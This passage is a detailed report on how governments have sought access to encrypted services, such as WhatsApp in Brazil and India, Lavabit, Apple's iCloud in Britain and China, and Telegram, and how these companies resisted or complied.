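The Supreme Court began to decide the underlying cases in May 2020. The prosecutor general's opinion, Procuradoria-Geral da República's *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403/SE* (2020), also called blocking disproportionate. Justice Edson Fachin's vote, *ADPF 403 / SE* (2023), went further and would bar any court order that demands access to end-to-end encrypted messages or otherwise weakens the encryption. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time to study the case, which suspended the trial. In 2025 researchers from a Recife institute analysed the votes cast so far for risks to encryption, and their session page at the Internet Governance Forum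 (2025) listed one of the two cases as still pending. In March 2026 Facebook's Brazilian subsidiary could still cite only individual justices' votes.

### India asks who sent it first

India's information technology rules of February 2021 require large messaging services to identify the first originator of a message when a court or an authorized official orders it. The government wanted to trace rumours and illegal material to their source. Companies need not disclose what any message contains, so on its face the requirement leaves encryption alone.

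In practice the company would have to make every message traceable, because it cannot know which one an official will ask about. It could attach the author's identity to each message and keep it attached whenever the message is forwarded. Or it could store a fingerprint of each message, a short code computed from the text, along with the first sender's name. Anyone with a copy of a message could then compute its fingerprint and ask the company who sent it first. Changing one character would produce a different fingerprint, so a careful propagandist could avoid being traced, while people who merely forwarded a rumour could still be identified.

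The security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan told MediaNama (2021) that tracing and end-to-end encryption could not coexist. WhatsApp made the same argument when it sued the Indian government in May 2021. It also said that tracing would require it to collect and store data on billions of messages a day, according to JURIST's *India high court issues notice to government in WhatsApp challenge* (2021).

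By April 2024, nearly three years after WhatsApp sued, the two sides had yet to argue the case in full. At a hearing that month, the Delhi High Court asked whether any other country had such a rule. "Not even in Brazil," WhatsApp's lawyer replied, according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The judges said that privacy was not an absolute right and put the case off until August.

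Delay suits WhatsApp because it can keep its encryption while it waits. But in India the company can no longer simply say that it has no way to comply, because the rule requires it to create one. Its lawyer instead warned that if the court told WhatsApp to break encryption, "then WhatsApp goes". That was a serious warning in a country where Outlook Business' *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?* put the number of WhatsApp users at more than 400 million.

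### What encryption leaves exposed

WhatsApp and Signal use much the same encryption, but WhatsApp can give investigators far more. Facebook Brasil's *Esclarecimentos complementares à oitiva realizada em 24/02/2026* (2026), a letter to a Senate inquiry into organized crime, explains that WhatsApp holds no master keys and that the keys change with every message. It then lists what the police can have anyway:

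- basic account details, the profile photo and any changes of phone number
- six months of access logs for Brazilian numbers
- the user's address book
- data on the user's groups and channels

A detective trying to map a gang may learn more from a suspect's address book and groups than from the messages. According to the letter, Brazilian police regularly tell WhatsApp that its data has helped their investigations. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible.

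In August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court was considering whether investigators need a court order to get metadata such as IP data. Justice Cristiano Zanin voted that they do, except in extreme, life-threatening emergencies, and the court then suspended the case, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF suspende julgamento sobre acesso a dados de IP sem ordem judicial* (2026).

An order can also require a company to start collecting data it does not keep. Proton, a Swiss email provider, stores its users' mail in a form it cannot read, and it used to advertise that it kept no IP logs by default. In 2021, French police investigating climate activists in Paris asked Switzerland for help, and the Swiss authorities ordered Proton to record the IP address of one account. Proton complied, saying it had no way to appeal. The address helped the police identify the user, though the emails stayed unreadable.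 Proton's claim about logs had been true until the order came, and the company reworded it afterwards.

When WhatsApp receives an interception order in Brazil, it routinely records how the target's account interacts with others, for up to 15 days. Signal's two timestamps reflect only what it stores. Other information passes through its servers as it delivers messages, and Signal's protection against a logging order is that it built its service to learn as little as possible from that traffic.

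Backups can expose the messages themselves. WhatsApp backups are off by default, and users who turn them on can choose whether to encrypt them end to end. If Ben backs up his chats without that encryption, his cloud provider holds a readable copy of Ana's messages, and she has no say in it. Apple could still read iCloud backups after iOS 8, which is how the FBI got Farook's older backups. WhatsApp also receives up to five of the most recent messages in a chat when a user reports it.

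Police can also bypass the company by hacking the phone itself, where the messages are readable. In 2020 French police installed malware on the handsets of EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read its users' messages for weeks. In Brazil, the prosecutor general's office has asked the Supreme Court to regulate state spyware, and 33 participants spoke at a two-day hearing, Data Privacy Brasil reports. Hacking usually costs more per suspect than serving a warrant on a company, so it pushes police to be selective. It also gives governments a reason to keep quiet about security flaws that endanger everyone else.

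### When the law demands the ability

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would have let authorities order messaging services to detect child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted chats. The European Union has argued over the proposal for years. Users' phones would probably have checked each image before encrypting it. The encryption would still work as designed, but the company would have software on those phones that inspected private messages and reported matches. Once that software existed, a government could ask the company to look for other things.

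The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages from compulsory scanning. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position and left it voluntary. They did so because too few of them would vote for a requirement, not because engineers had won the argument. Critics still worried that the draft's duty to reduce risks could push companies to scan anyway.

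A system that the company itself cannot open can defeat an order to produce data because such orders cover only what the company has, and courts generally do not punish someone for failing to do the impossible. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice and its federal courts have set aside sanctions on that ground, according to Facebook Brasil. US courts are much less forgiving when someone destroys their own ability to comply after an order arrives, but Apple had finished iOS 8 more than a year before the FBI held Farook's phone.

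But the company chose the design that made compliance impossible, and a legislature can forbid that choice. India's rule forbids designs that make messages untraceable. Britain's secret notice to Apple did much the same for encrypted iCloud storage, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Fachin's vote would bar Brazilian judges from issuing such orders, if enough of his colleagues agree.

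## Shutting the service down

Lavabit had only part of the protection that Signal has. Ladar Levison's small email company in Dallas encrypted its paying customers' stored mail so that, in theory, only they could read it. But Lavabit kept the private keys to the traffic between its servers and its users, and in August 2013 a federal judge made Levison hand them over. He then closed the company. The court has since unsealed most of the record, so readers can follow the case almost day by day.

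### One user's records

On 10 June 2013, the day after Edward Snowden identified himself as the source of leaked documents about US surveillance, a magistrate judge ordered Lavabit to produce one user's account details and connection records. The user was Snowden, which was confirmed only in 2016, when the government failed to black out his name in a court document. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not object to such orders on principle, and said he had answered at least two dozen subpoenas over the years. Prosecutors complained that this time he sent very little.

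On 28 June the court authorized a pen register on the account. For email, this device records metadata, including the user's login IP address. The order, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia later unsealed, ran for 60 days, excluded subject lines and barred Levison from telling anyone about the device or the investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in its appeal brief, *Brief of the United States* (2013), that live IP addresses can help locate a fugitive, though the public already knew that Snowden was in a Moscow airport when the court issued the order.

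FBI agents visited Levison at home that day. By their account, he told them that the user had turned on Lavabit's encryption, and that he could get past it but did not want to "defeat [its] own system". The same day, a magistrate judge ordered him to supply unencrypted data and warned him of criminal contempt. Levison later told the trial judge, Claude Hilton, that the agents had misunderstood him. He said he could not decrypt stored mail and held only the keys to traffic.

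The FBI needed those keys because an encrypted connection encrypts the "to" and "from" lines along with the messages. Its device had to decrypt the whole stream to pick out the parts it could lawfully record. The same keys could also decrypt every other customer's traffic. The FBI installed the device at Lavabit's internet provider in July, but without the keys it could not tell which traffic was Snowden's.

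### Levison's offer

On 13 July, Levison offered to record the account's logins, IP addresses and addressing lines himself and deliver them at the end of the 60 days for $2,000. Daily deliveries would cost another $1,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time and doubted that the price was reasonable.

Levison's lawyer, Jesse Binnall, renewed the offer at a hearing on 1 August, estimating that the programming would take 20 to 40 hours. Judge Hilton pointed out that the government would have to trust Levison's data. "And you won't trust the government," he said. "So why would the government trust you?" Binnall answered that the Fourth Amendment exists to put checks on the government. The lead prosecutor, James Trump, assured Hilton that the device would filter the stream automatically and that no one would see or store other customers' data. In writing, prosecutors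 had compared the keys to the front door of an apartment building, which a landlord might have to unlock so that agents could search one apartment.

An independent check on the device might have addressed both sides' concerns. The June order required the FBI to record what its device collected and how it was set up, but only the court would see that record, under seal. Levison asked for an outside audit in July, and Hilton refused.

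Levison's offer was closer to normal practice than it sounded at the hearing. Prosecutors acknowledged in the same filing that a provider does not have to disclose its key if it can run a pen register with its own software. But Levison made the offer two weeks late, after ignoring the FBI's attempts to reach him. When agents came to his apartment with a subpoena, they saw him leave through the back and drive away. By August the government had little reason to believe he would send complete data on time.

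### Eleven pages of tiny type

Binnall asked for five days to deliver the keys, and Hilton gave him about one. On the afternoon of 2 August, Levison handed the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. It contained five 512-character keys. The FBI would have had to type in all 2,560 characters, and one mistake would have made the result useless, according to WAMC's *How Snowden's Email Provider Tried To Foil The FBI Using Tiny Font* (2013).

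Prosecutors demanded an electronic copy of the keys by the morning of 5 August. When it did not arrive, Hilton imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. In July prosecutors had suggested $1,000 a day, but Hilton had declined to punish a refusal that had not yet happened. On 7 August, at about 11 a.m., Levison left a disk containing the keys at the FBI's Dallas office.

The Justice Department dates the closure to the same day, but most accounts put it on 8 August, when users found a notice in place of the login page. Levison wrote that he would not become "complicit in crimes against the American people" and that he could not legally explain. According to the ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key*, he believed Lavabit could no longer present itself as secure once it had given up its keys.

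Prosecutors had pointed out that he could replace the keys for about $100 once the surveillance ended. Until then, though, he would have been running a service that customers thought was private while the FBI held its keys, and he could not have warned them. Hilton had even refused to let him discuss the matter with members of Congress. Closing the service was the only way he could warn customers without describing the order.

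### The question the appeals court left open

Levison appealed the contempt finding. The pen register law requires providers to give the "information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed to install one. Lavabit argued that this meant help with attaching the device, and that Congress would not have used such general words to let the government demand encryption keys. The Justice Department replied that the clause on tracing incoming messages covers "installation and operation", and that a device that cannot read the traffic does not operate.

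No appeals court had decided this question, and the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states did not either. In *In re Under Seal* (April 2014), Judge Agee wrote for a unanimous panel that upheld the contempt finding because Lavabit had not made the argument to Hilton. Levison, appearing without a lawyer in July, had said in one sentence that surrendering the keys would compromise his network. Binnall's later motion challenged the search warrant and a subpoena for the keys, but not the pen register order, and he agreed at the hearing that the government was entitled to the data. Appeals courts rarely consider new arguments unless the trial judge made a fundamental error, and Lavabit never tried to show one.

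Lavabit's constitutional argument failed for a related reason. The company argued that a warrant for keys to every account was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. But Hilton had based his order on both the pen register order and the warrant. Since the pen register order was enough to support the contempt finding, the judges did not consider the warrant. *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*, a Just Security analysis, found little in the opinion to suggest how the court would have ruled on the keys themselves.

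The outcome is harsh on a one-man company. Levison had to find a lawyer for a secret case in a distant state, on a question without precedent, and the judges held that appearing without one did not excuse his failure to raise arguments. In the Brooklyn iPhone case, by contrast, Orenstein had prompted Apple to address whether the law allowed the order. Still, Levison had a lawyer at the second hearing, and Agee noted that he had never claimed he could not afford one.

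### Closing before an order arrives

Hours after Lavabit closed, Silent Circle shut down its own encrypted email service, Silent Mail. The company said it had received no subpoena, warrant or other demand, but its chief executive, Mike Janke, expected the government to come because some of its customers were prominent, according to Engadget's *Silent Circle follows Lavabit's example, shuts down its secure email service* (2013). The company wrote that it could "see the writing on the wall", as Scientific American's *Silent Circle follows Lavabit in shuttering encrypted e-mail* reported.

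Silent Circle also had a technical reason for shutting down its email service. Standard email exposes metadata even when the text is encrypted. Jon Callas, the chief technology officer, wrote that email protocols leak too much information to match the security of real-time communication, according to Tom's Guide's *Silent Circle Follows Lavabit, Shuts Down Secure Email Service*. The company held keys that could open customers' mail. It kept selling encrypted calls, texts and video, which did not depend on such keys.

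Because Silent Circle had received no order, it could erase the keys without disobeying a court, and no gag order stopped it from explaining why. Once it had erased the only copies, nobody could use them to decrypt stored mail or previously recorded traffic. When Levison closed Lavabit, the FBI already had a copy of his keys on a disk. As Agee observed, a stolen or surrendered private key can sometimes decrypt past communications as well as new ones. Nothing in the record suggests that the government used Lavabit's keys that way, but closing the service could not have prevented it.

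The early closure also did less harm to the company. Silent Circle gave up one product, and its revenue had recently jumped 400 percent, according to *Encryption App Silent Circle Shuts Down E-Mail Service 'To Prevent Spying'* (Olson, 2013). Its email customers were hurt more, because they lost their mail almost without warning.

A third company, CryptoSeal, closed its consumer VPN service (which hides a user's internet traffic from outsiders) in October 2013, while Lavabit's appeal was pending. The company explained that its system could not record what a pen register order usually requires, so it might have to surrender the encryption keys to the entire system. CryptoSeal erased its keys as it closed. It shut down the service because of the government's legal argument, before any court had ruled on whether that argument was correct.

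### Whether closing is obstruction

On the day Lavabit closed, James Trump emailed Levison's lawyer saying that Levison may have "violated the court order", a source told NBC News. The network reported that people took this as a possible threat to charge him with contempt. Levison said publicly that he could be arrested. The Justice Department later complained in its brief that the closing notice and his interviews had alerted all of Lavabit's users, including the target. But prosecutors never charged him over the closure, so no court has ruled on whether it was a crime.

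Prosecutors would have had difficulty charging Levison with breaking the gag order because his notice named no user and described no order, though readers could guess a good deal from it. They might also have argued that closing the service ended the help he owed them for the rest of the 60 days. The pen register law requires a provider to help with a device on its service, but does not explicitly require it to stay in business. In a 1965 labour case, *Textile Workers v. Darlington*, the Supreme Court said that an employer may close an entire business for any reason. That case did not involve surveillance, however, and a judge might be less tolerant of an owner who closed to defeat a warrant.

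Destroying data is legally much riskier than closing. A 2002 law allows up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one they only expect. Levison kept his customers' mail and surrendered the keys before he closed, which probably protected him, but it meant the FBI already had the keys. Silent Circle and CryptoSeal erased their keys so that the government could not obtain them, and would have been in legal danger if prosecutors could have shown that they were trying to defeat a particular investigation. A general fear of future orders is probably not enough for a conviction.

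### What Lavabit gained and lost

Levison's resistance kept most of the data from the government. The FBI missed six weeks of data while he delayed, and after he gave up the keys, it had about a day to use them before the traffic stopped. It is unclear how much this hurt the investigation, since Snowden may have used the account very little by then.

By shutting the service down, Levison lost a business he had spent nearly ten years building. His users lost access to their mail until October, when he briefly let them change their passwords and then download their messages. The contempt finding stood, and the government could still ask other providers for their keys.

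Closing Lavabit brought Levison the public attention that Hilton had denied him. In July, Trump had opposed unsealing the case, arguing that Levison wanted industry to litigate "as a surrogate for him". After Lavabit closed, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed briefs supporting him, and by 4 October the court had made 23 documents public, according to PR Newswire's *Majority of Lavabit Records Now Public* (2013). But the attention came too late to supply the arguments he had failed to make at trial.

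Threatening to shut down a service gives a company leverage only while the government needs the service to keep running. Investigators who want live data need it running, because a closed service produces none. The threat is weaker when the government wants something that would still exist after the shutdown, such as a company's encryption keys or an AI developer's model weights.

Levison spent the next few years designing a new email system, at first with Silent Circle. He told Ars Technica in 2014 that he wanted technology to "take the decision away from the will of man". Lavabit reopened on 20 January 2017 with end-to-end encryption. At the strictest setting, the company holds no key that could open a customer's mail. In November 2026 the service was still running but was not accepting new users.

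## Withdrawing a product or moving the company abroad

When Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, all his customers lost their email. A company that operates in many countries can give up less by withdrawing one product from one country, threatening to do so, or moving its staff and owners out of a government's reach. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from Britain, and it is still fighting the government in court over the notices that prompted the withdrawal.

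### The first British notice

In July 2023, when the government was planning to strengthen the Investigatory Powers Act, Apple had already threatened to remove FaceTime and iMessage from Britain rather than weaken their security. Parliament passed the changes in 2024 anyway. They extended technical capability notices to foreign companies that serve British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*.

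In January 2025 the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, gave Apple a notice about iCloud, which *The Washington Post* revealed on 7 February. Most of what the public knows about its terms comes from leaks and from "assumed facts". The tribunal told the government to agree these facts with Apple so that lawyers could argue in public without confirming anything. On those facts, Apple had to be able to disclose data from its cloud backup service and remove encryption where practicable. The duty covered iCloud users worldwide, including those who had never turned on Advanced Data Protection (ADP), which keeps the keys on users' devices.

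Even after a notice is issued, investigators need a warrant to obtain anyone's data. The warrant must cover a person, an organisation or a place, or several of them linked to one investigation, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The British think tank FIPR nevertheless called this bulk access in its *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice*, because Apple would have to keep the means to open every account. Criminals could threaten the staff who had those means, and other governments could order Apple to use them. The disagreement is much like the one over Lavabit's keys.

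The government's best argument is that it was asking for nothing new. Apple introduced ADP in Britain only in early 2023, and before then it could open most iCloud backups for the police, as it did with Farook's. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help investigators. But by that reasoning, once a company can open its customers' data, the government can stop it from ever giving up that ability.

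### Who lost protection

On 21 February 2025 Apple stopped letting people in Britain turn on Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. A notice on Apple's support site lists the affected data.

| iCloud user | Ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes | Fifteen kinds of data, including saved passwords and health records |
|---|---|---|
| In the UK, without ADP | Apple holds the keys, and the user can no longer change that | Only the user holds the keys |
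| In the UK, with ADP already on | Only the user holds the keys, for now | Only the user holds the keys |
| Outside the UK | The user can choose to hold the keys | Only the user holds the keys |

The loss is larger than the list of ten suggests, because the backups of British users without ADP can include their iMessage chats.

Two people in Britain can therefore own the same phone and have different protection, as MacAnorak's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026) pointed out. Apple cannot switch ADP off remotely because the keys are on users' devices, so it plans to give existing users a period in which to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their accounts. By late November 2026, 21 months after withdrawing ADP, Apple had still not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). So far, the people who have lost out are those who had not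 turned ADP on in time. Most Apple users never turn it on, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Breaks Silence on UK Probe, Removes Data Protection Tool*, which cited *The Washington Post*.

The FBI got no more data from Lavabit after Levison closed it, but after Apple withdrew ADP, its British customers kept using iCloud, with keys that Apple held and could use when it received a warrant. Apple kept its promise never to build a back door, but for new British users the government got most of what a back door would have given it. Users abroad benefited from the refusal, because Apple did not withdraw ADP anywhere else.

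### The bid for secrecy and the pressure from Washington

Apple went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Home Office asked the judges to keep the whole case secret. In March 2025 it objected even to a public notice of the hearing that would not have named the parties. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, replied that a hearing entirely in secret would be "a truly extraordinary step". They still held the 14 March hearing in private, reasoning that admitting campaigners or the press would reveal the facts the government wanted to protect.

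On 7 April the judges refused to keep the "bare details" of the case secret, so the public learned that Apple was suing the home secretary over her power to issue notices. In deciding this, they had to accept her view of the risk to national security unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. They explained what was wrong with her view only in a private judgment.

Meanwhile, US officials were pressing the British government. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote that a back door into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump told *The Spectator* that he had told the British "you can't do this". In July a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into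 Americans' data.

In September the Home Office issued a second notice that covered only British users, the *Financial Times* reported on 1 October. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that the US administration had stopped pressing Britain to rescind the order. US pressure had achieved Gabbard's aim of protecting Americans, but British users had no comparable ally.

### The second notice and the second case

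Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* noted that it was unclear how Apple would apply the narrower notice, since it would have to tell a British citizen from an American living in London, and what would happen to a British citizen living in the United States. Caroline Wilson Palow, the legal director of Privacy International, thought the new order might threaten security worldwide as much as the old one had. That would be true if Apple had to build a new way into encrypted accounts, but much less so if it could comply by not offering ADP in Britain, as it seems to have done.

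On 6 October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's case, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Computer Weekly that Apple might have doubted it could win against an order limited to British users (*Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Nobody outside the talks knows whether he was right. Privacy International and Liberty continued their own claim, which they had filed the day before the March hearing.

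Apple returned to the tribunal in July 2026 with a complaint about the narrower notice, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which cited the *Financial Times*. Neither Apple nor the government has explained the nine-month gap. The tribunal had planned to hear the campaigners' claim in December 2026, but after Apple's return the parties agreed that this date was impractical.

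### The judgment of 19 November 2026

Before the trial, the tribunal had to decide whether the government could keep refusing to say whether it had given Apple a notice. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner had let the Home Office refuse a freedom of information request about the notice without saying whether one existed (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tribunal decided differently ([2026] UKIPTrib 9).

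The Home Office said in evidence that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny the notice, and that leak investigations had not found a source for the press reports. It gave no details of those investigations. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) noted that the department also offered no assessment that the April 2025 ruling had damaged national security. The judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to *The Times* and the *Financial Times*.

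The judges also found that the government had departed from its own policy by letting Apple brief senior US officials. They wrote that anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, and pointed out that Google's chatbot would give the answer to anyone who asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

The ruling makes the government's secrecy harder to defend, but the judges sided with the government on one point, accepting that publishing all the evidence and the notice's terms would damage national security. They will decide later which details can be published. At the September hearing, they had excluded the campaigners from one part and both the campaigners and Apple from another (*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson 2026). A barrister appointed by the tribunal argued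 for whoever was absent.

The trial should take place in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public:

- whether the power reaches interception outside the United Kingdom
- whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers

Apple's second public argument is that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. This argument matters most for British users because, if it succeeds, Apple would have no obvious reason to keep ADP out of Britain. Parliament could then change the law, as Congress did after Microsoft won its case. A win on the first argument would help users abroad more. The government could also settle or withdraw from the case to avoid revealing more, which would leave the question open for other companies.

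### When a threat to leave carries weight

A threat to leave can work only if the government would rather keep the service without access to its data than lose the service. That depends on how many people use the service, who they are, and whether another service could replace it. The government must also believe the company would leave, which is more plausible if the company earns little in the country.

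Leaving a country works only if it puts the company out of the government's reach. The government can still arrest employees who stay behind, seize offices and servers, or block the app for users in the country. An AI developer with data centres there would have far more to leave behind than a messaging company would.

### Google and Chinese search

China showed in 2010 that it could do without Google's search engine. Google had run a censored version, Google.cn, since January 2006. In January 2010 it disclosed a cyberattack from China whose targets included the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and announced that it was "no longer willing to continue censoring our results" (Google, 2010). On 22 March it began redirecting Google.cn visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which has a separate legal system. Beijing condemned the move (*Google stops China censorship, Beijing condemns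 move*, 2010).

After the redirect, Google no longer removed results, which left censorship to the state, whose network filters could still cut the connection when someone in Beijing searched for a banned term. The authorities then threatened not to renew the licence Google needed to run a website in China. On 28 June Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to *Google to Cease Google.hk Redirect, Bowing to Pressure in China* (Boulton, 2010). Officials renewed the licence in July.

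Google's exit from China was partial. It kept its research staff and some of its sales staff there, which left the government with people it could punish. The company's March statement stressed that executives in the United States had made the decisions, and that none of its employees in China "can, or should, be held responsible for them" (Google, 2010). Companies rarely say publicly that they fear for their staff.

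Google had about a third of the Chinese search market before it left, and Baidu, its Chinese rival, had most of the rest. Users could therefore switch to Baidu, which followed the censorship rules, and Google's share collapsed. In 2014 China blocked nearly all of Google's remaining services, including Gmail. By 2018 Google was secretly developing another censored search engine for China, under the name Dragonfly. After protests by its staff, Google told Congress in 2019 that it had ended the project.

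Google stopped censoring, as it had set out to do. But its departure gave Chinese users little more information than before and removed a competitor that the authorities had found difficult.

### BlackBerry in Pakistan and India

BlackBerry was more successful in Pakistan, a much smaller market. Its enterprise service, BES, let businesses run their own servers and hold their own encryption keys, so BlackBerry could not read the traffic. In July 2015 Pakistan's telecoms regulator told mobile operators to stop carrying the service by the end of November, citing security. BlackBerry (2015) said that Pakistan was "essentially demanding unfettered access" to its enterprise customers' information, and announced that it would leave the country.

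The regulator postponed the deadline by a month. On 31 December Marty Beard, BlackBerry's chief operating officer, announced that Pakistan had rescinded the order and that the company would stay. Beard (2015), in *Continuing our Operations in Pakistan*, thanked the government for accepting that BlackBerry could not provide the content of this traffic or access to the servers.

Pakistan lost little by giving way, since BlackBerry was in decline by 2015 and the customers at risk were mostly businesses and other organisations that the government had reason to keep happy. But the public account of the talks comes from BlackBerry, so it is hard to know how much the threat influenced Pakistan's decision, or whether the company offered anything in return.

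The company had been more accommodating in India. In 2010 the Indian government threatened to shut down BlackBerry's encrypted services unless Indian security agencies could read the messages. BlackBerry had about a million customers there, and the market was growing fast. Over the next three years the company put a server in Mumbai and helped build a system that let the authorities intercept consumer messages and email. The system did not cover enterprise traffic, because BlackBerry did not have the encryption keys.

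So the enterprise service kept its protection in both countries. Christopher Parsons of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab explained that BlackBerry did hold the keys to its consumer messages. It had never promised to withhold those in Pakistan, and it said it was happy to help with criminal investigations. Its threat to leave defended the enterprise service, which it had already built so that it could not comply.

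### Signal's threats to Britain and Sweden

Signal has less revenue to lose by leaving a country than Apple or BlackBerry, because it is a non-profit funded mainly by donations and sells nothing in most of the countries where people use it. In February 2023 its president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC that Signal would "absolutely, 100% walk" from Britain if the Online Safety Bill forced it to weaken its encryption. The bill gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, the power to require services to scan private messages for child abuse material. WhatsApp also said it would not comply.

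In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only when scanning was technically feasible, and the government accepted that no suitable technology existed. Parliament then passed the bill with the power still in it. Signal stayed in the UK, and its encryption is unchanged. Signal won a statement about when Ofcom would use the power, but a later government could decide that the statement no longer applies.

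In early 2025, the Swedish government was preparing a law that would make messaging services store messages for the police. Whittaker told the broadcaster SVT that Signal would leave Sweden rather than comply. The Swedish armed forces, which had told their staff to use Signal for unclassified calls and messages, also objected, warning that the law would create weaknesses that others could exploit. A government that wants access to Signal messages has to weigh that against its own military's wish to use the service.

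If Signal did leave Britain or Sweden, users there would not necessarily lose it. Iran blocks the app, so Signal has asked volunteers abroad to run proxy servers, which relay traffic through addresses the block does not cover. A company with no local office or revenue can ignore an order, leaving the government to decide whether to block an app that its own officials use.

### VKontakte and Telegram

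Pavel Durov founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in 2006, and later moved himself and his next company out of the country. In December 2011, during protests over a disputed parliamentary election, the FSB, Russia's main domestic security agency, told VKontakte to close opposition groups on the site. Durov refused and posted a picture of a hooded dog sticking out its tongue.

Two years later, by his account, the FSB demanded personal data on the organisers of groups supporting the protests in Ukraine, and he refused again. By then he was losing control of VKontakte. In April 2013 an investment fund had bought 48 percent of the company from his two co-founders, and in January 2014 he sold his own 12 percent. In April 2014, days after he published the FSB's demands, the company dismissed him as chief executive, and he left the country. By September the internet group Mail.ru,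 part of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov's holdings, owned all of VKontakte.

Durov never handed over the data, but his users' accounts stayed with the company's new owners. Leaving protected Durov but did nothing for the users who had trusted him. The founders of Yandex, Russia's largest search company, faced the same problem when they sold their business.

He and his brother Nikolai launched Telegram in 2013 and ran it from abroad, eventually from Dubai. In 2017 the FSB ordered Telegram to help it decode the messages of six users whom it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that these users had turned on its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats", so it could not comply without weakening the encryption for everyone. A court fined the company 800,000 roubles, and in April 2018 another court ordered Telegram blocked.

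To get around the block, Telegram moved its traffic through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, responded by blocking millions of those companies' internet addresses, which disrupted shops, banks and other businesses that had nothing to do with Telegram. Most Telegram users could still connect, and government departments kept publishing news on the app. In June 2020 Roskomnadzor lifted the block, saying that Durov was willing to help fight terrorism and extremism. Telegram said it had not given up any keys.

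Russia could not reach Telegram's staff or servers, so it had to act against the users, and it lacked the technology to do that precisely. In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case brought by a Telegram user, that Russia's order to Telegram to decode messages threatened everyone's privacy and was disproportionate. Russia had already left the court's system, but Britain remains in it, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal must take the ruling into account when it considers Apple's notice.

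A 2019 law made Russian internet providers install state equipment that can recognise and slow a particular app's traffic without blocking whole ranges of addresses. Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on Telegram in August 2025 and began slowing the app itself in February 2026, the same month Russia blocked WhatsApp. Durov, now on Russia's wanted list, is still out of its reach in Dubai, but the government can restrict the app for his users in Russia.

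### Durov's arrest in France

On 24 August 2024 French police arrested Durov, who had become a French citizen in 2021, as he got off his private jet at Le Bourget airport near Paris. Four days later investigating judges placed him under formal investigation for suspected offences that included complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions and refusing to give the authorities information they had lawfully requested. They set bail at €5 million, barred him from leaving France and made him report to a police station twice a week.

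On 23 September Durov announced that Telegram would give the authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. Its earlier privacy policy had allowed this only for terrorism suspects. He said little had changed in practice, because Telegram had been answering some requests in criminal cases since 2018.

Telegram's transparency reports, which *404 Media* examined, show that it fulfilled 14 requests from US authorities in the first nine months of 2024, affecting 108 users. By the end of the year the total was 900 requests, affecting 2,253 users. The United States had not arrested anyone, so the French case seems to have had an effect well beyond France. Some of the rise may have come from police sending more requests once they learned that Telegram would answer.

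Telegram could comply because its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted and it keeps the phone numbers people sign up with. Even if Signal's founder had been arrested in the same way, Signal would have had only two timestamps to hand over.

France let Durov travel to Dubai in March 2025 and lifted the remaining limits on his movements that November, though the investigation stayed open. Telegram kept its new disclosure policy after the travel ban ended. Durov had moved his company out of Russia's reach, but then behaved as if no other government had authority over him. The founder of a global app can face legal action in any country he visits, especially one where he is a citizen.

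### Apple's arrangement in China

A Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 required companies to store Chinese users' data inside the country. Apple complied and has not threatened to leave China over iCloud. In February 2018 it moved its mainland customers' iCloud accounts to a service run by Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company that the Guizhou provincial government set up. It also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China. Before that, Chinese investigators who wanted iCloud data had to go through the US legal system.

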